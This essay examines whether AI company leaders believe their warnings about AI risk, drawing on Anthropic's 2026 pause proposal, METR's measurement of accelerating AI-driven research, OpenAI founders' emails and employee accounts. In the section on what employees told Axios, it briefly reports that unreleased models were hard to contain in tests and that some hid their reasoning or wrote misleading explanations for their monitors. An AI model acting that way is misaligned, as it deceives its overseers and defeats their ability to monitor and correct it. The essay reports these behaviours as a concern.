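A company that is racing only because others are should be willing to stop if the others do too. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. Quartz (2026) reported that they called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, and Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems.

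Clark and Favaro wrote that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Without global coordination, they added, companies would have to make hard safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026). Their conditions were that all the leading labs take part and that each have a credible way to show it had slowed. They suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details.

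In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of the offer, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," and added that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the timing, since Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share offering only days earlier. The Internet Governance Project rejected the premise. It had published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

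Giansiracusa's two criticisms support each other. Suppose a company that doesn't believe its own warnings would lose 50 units of value from a pause but gain 5 from the good publicity of offering one. If there is a 1% chance that rivals accept, the company's average loss from offering is 0.5, so it gains by making the offer. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is 10, so the company keeps quiet. A company's willingness to join a pause is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes when a pause is less likely.

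Anthropic could have made its offer more revealing by making it easier to accept. For example, it could have signed a pledge to pause for a stated period, with agreed inspectors, that would bind it automatically once three named rivals signed. Clark and Favaro instead asked for the *option* of a pause, and the company said it would spend the coming months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether one could work.

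A coordinated slowdown looked more plausible by September, when the leaders of several other large AI companies joined Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in calling for one (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). As the chance of agreement rises, both offers and refusals become more informative. But in November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". This needn't contradict the June post, because someone can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now. Still, the November statement suggests that Amodei would not have been eager for rivals to take up a pause straight away.

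### Whether stopping alone would work as an alarm

Some people who share Anthropic's fears think it should pause without waiting for an agreement. In online debates since the June post, they have argued that governments couldn't ignore a pause by one company. One proposal is for Anthropic to stop improving its models for three months, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask its rivals to join a common effort on safety. Supporters doubt that anyone could gain a decisive lead in that time. They point out that officials in several countries took AI more seriously after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and think a full pause would have a much bigger effect.

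Opponents reply that the Mythos decision worked because the danger was specific and other people could confirm it. If Anthropic stopped because of a general fear about future models, officials might be baffled and then lose interest, especially if it started again three months later with little to show. OpenAI's board made a drastic decision in 2023 without producing convincing evidence for it, and the decision went badly. Stopping would also probably work as a warning only once, so Anthropic might do better to wait until researchers at other companies are frightened too. A long stop would eventually cost Anthropic the revenue that pays for its safety research.

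These are disagreements about politics, not about how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. A general pause would halve it to 10%, but if Anthropic stopped and nobody followed, the risk would rise to 22%. Stopping would then lower the risk only if it had more than a one-in-six chance of setting off a general pause. Two people who agreed on all these risks would make opposite decisions if one put that chance at 5% and the other at 30%.

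Stopping unilaterally would still be the most convincing evidence a company could give that it believes its warnings, since a company that didn't believe them would be giving up its most valuable business over a danger it thought imaginary. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November was too short, and left too much other research running, to show how rivals or governments would respond to a real stop.

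### Pacing at twice the speed

From mid-August to late October 2026, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, METR used internal data and about 15 employee interviews to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that the pace was about twice that of a year earlier. On standard tests, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

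The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

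On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei compared progress in AI to driving a car. He said a driver used to doing 60 miles an hour could now do 200, and Anthropic had chosen to do perhaps 90 and spend the rest of its new capacity on building models properly. By this analogy, Anthropic is going slower than it could but still 50% faster than it used to, and METR's central estimate would put its speed at 120 rather than 90.

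The finding therefore doesn't show that Amodei lied. Most of the year that METR measured also came before he called for a slowdown on 12 September, so the estimate shows how fast Anthropic was moving when he made the call, not whether it slowed down afterwards. But outsiders can't check a company's claim that it is moving more slowly than it could, because only the company knows how fast it could move. A company that didn't believe its own warnings could therefore make the same claim while moving as fast as it liked.

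METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said the public version of the report understated how much development was accelerating.

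Anthropic made its models sound less powerful about three months before selling shares, which fits poorly with the theory that it exaggerates their power to attract investors. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's reputation for candour, because a company might understate its speed to avoid admitting that it had reached a limit in its own safety policy. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress, which involves a doubling of speed plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

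Anthropic invited METR in, knowing that the results might embarrass it. A company that wasn't worried would have had less reason to let outsiders document an acceleration that its own chief executive calls dangerous. The findings weaken the idea that Anthropic is only keeping pace with reckless rivals, because a company that doubles its speed forces others to respond. They are stronger evidence that Anthropic contributes to the race than that it doesn't believe its warnings.

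### What leaders wrote in private or before they had products

Since companies' conduct fits both belief and disbelief, it helps to look at what their leaders said when they had less reason to perform. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the founders' private emails. On 25 May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

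Altman was therefore using the replacement argument before he had a company to defend, which makes it less likely that he invented it later as an excuse. But the email was also a pitch to Musk, who was rich, already frightened of AI and wary of Google. An ambitious person who didn't fear AI would have known to write much the same thing.

A 2017 email is harder to explain as flattery. During a dispute over who would run OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its other founders, told Musk they feared he could end up with absolute control over a superhuman AI. Musk, their main funder, reacted by threatening to stop paying. They probably wouldn't have risked his money over who might control such an AI if they had thought it was a fantasy. The email is good evidence that they expected AI to become extremely powerful, but they were worried about a dictator, not extinction. Brockman's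 private diary from the same year, which also became evidence in the case, shows him wondering how he could make $1 billion, so he evidently had financial ambitions alongside his fears.

Witnesses at the 2026 trial testified under oath, so they could have been charged with perjury for lying. But the testimony of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley bears mainly on whether Altman was honest with his colleagues, and a person can mislead a board about many things and still be afraid of AI.

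Altman was not the only leader to warn about AI before he had anything to sell. Shane Legg discussed the need to prepare for superintelligence to avert disaster in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, when he was at Google and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase and avoids relying on extreme scenarios.

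An early record can offset much of the evidence from scaling. Suppose 60% of leaders who believe the warnings today would have such a record, against 10% of those who don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. A listener who first put the chance that a leader believes the warnings at 50%, then lowered it to 17% because the company kept scaling, would raise it back to 55%. One who had lowered it only to 44% would raise it to 83%. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent and that leaders' views don't change. Someone who was frightened in 2015 may since have been reassured by better safety techniques, or by becoming very rich.

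### What employees told Axios

In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had proved hard to contain in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

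The sources were anonymous, so they gained no fame and risked their jobs only if someone identified them. Frightening stories about secret models might also help the share price, and many employees own shares. But several of these sources also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, or might put profits before safety, which an employee trying to promote the company would be unlikely to say. The report is good evidence that fear is common among staff, and that some believe in the danger strongly enough to want their own work to end.

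The evidence about executives is more ambiguous. Samuel Marks had written in September that more senior employees were more worried, and Coxon had said that executives were more frightened than they let on, but Mills's sources thought executives weren't worried enough. Perhaps Marks was thinking of senior researchers and Mills's sources of senior managers. Or both groups may have observed the same executives, and the employees Axios spoke to may have assumed that executives weren't afraid because they weren't acting. That would be the revealed-preference argument again, though these employees can observe executives much more closely than outsiders can.

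An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If either company withholds a finished model it could profitably sell, and outside evaluators confirm the reason, the employees' account of what the company believes will be much easier to judge.

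### Believing without acting

People often fail to act on their beliefs, a problem philosophers have discussed as weakness of will since Aristotle. Many smokers sincerely believe that cigarettes may kill them. A homeowner in San Francisco can accept that a big earthquake is likely and still put off strengthening the house for 20 years. A company could likewise believe its warnings and continue scaling.

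An AI executive has stronger reasons than most people to put off action. The danger is uncertain and in the future, while the rewards for continuing come every quarter. Responsibility is spread over several companies, so each can think that its contribution makes little difference. Clever people are also good at finding arguments for what they already want to do. A chief executive who at first honestly questioned whether to build AI may no longer do so after several years and several billion dollars of investment.

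The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that in some cases there is no simple answer to whether a person believes something. He thinks believing something consists partly of being ready to say it is true and partly of acting and feeling as if it were. Someone who talks about extinction with conviction, and then plans a product launch and a pension as usual, is somewhere between believing in the danger and not believing in it. If that describes many AI executives, they aren't lying when they give warnings, but the warnings are a poor guide to what they will do.

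Companies make decisions collectively, which further complicates inferring their beliefs from their actions. For example, each of a board's three directors might vote to stop scaling only if they think both that the danger is serious and that stopping would reduce it.

| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would stopping reduce it? | Vote to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
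| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors believe the warning, and two think that stopping would help, but only one holds both views, so the board votes two to one to continue. Nobody is lying or weak-willed. An outsider who saw only the decision and inferred that the directors disbelieved the warning would be wrong about two of them.
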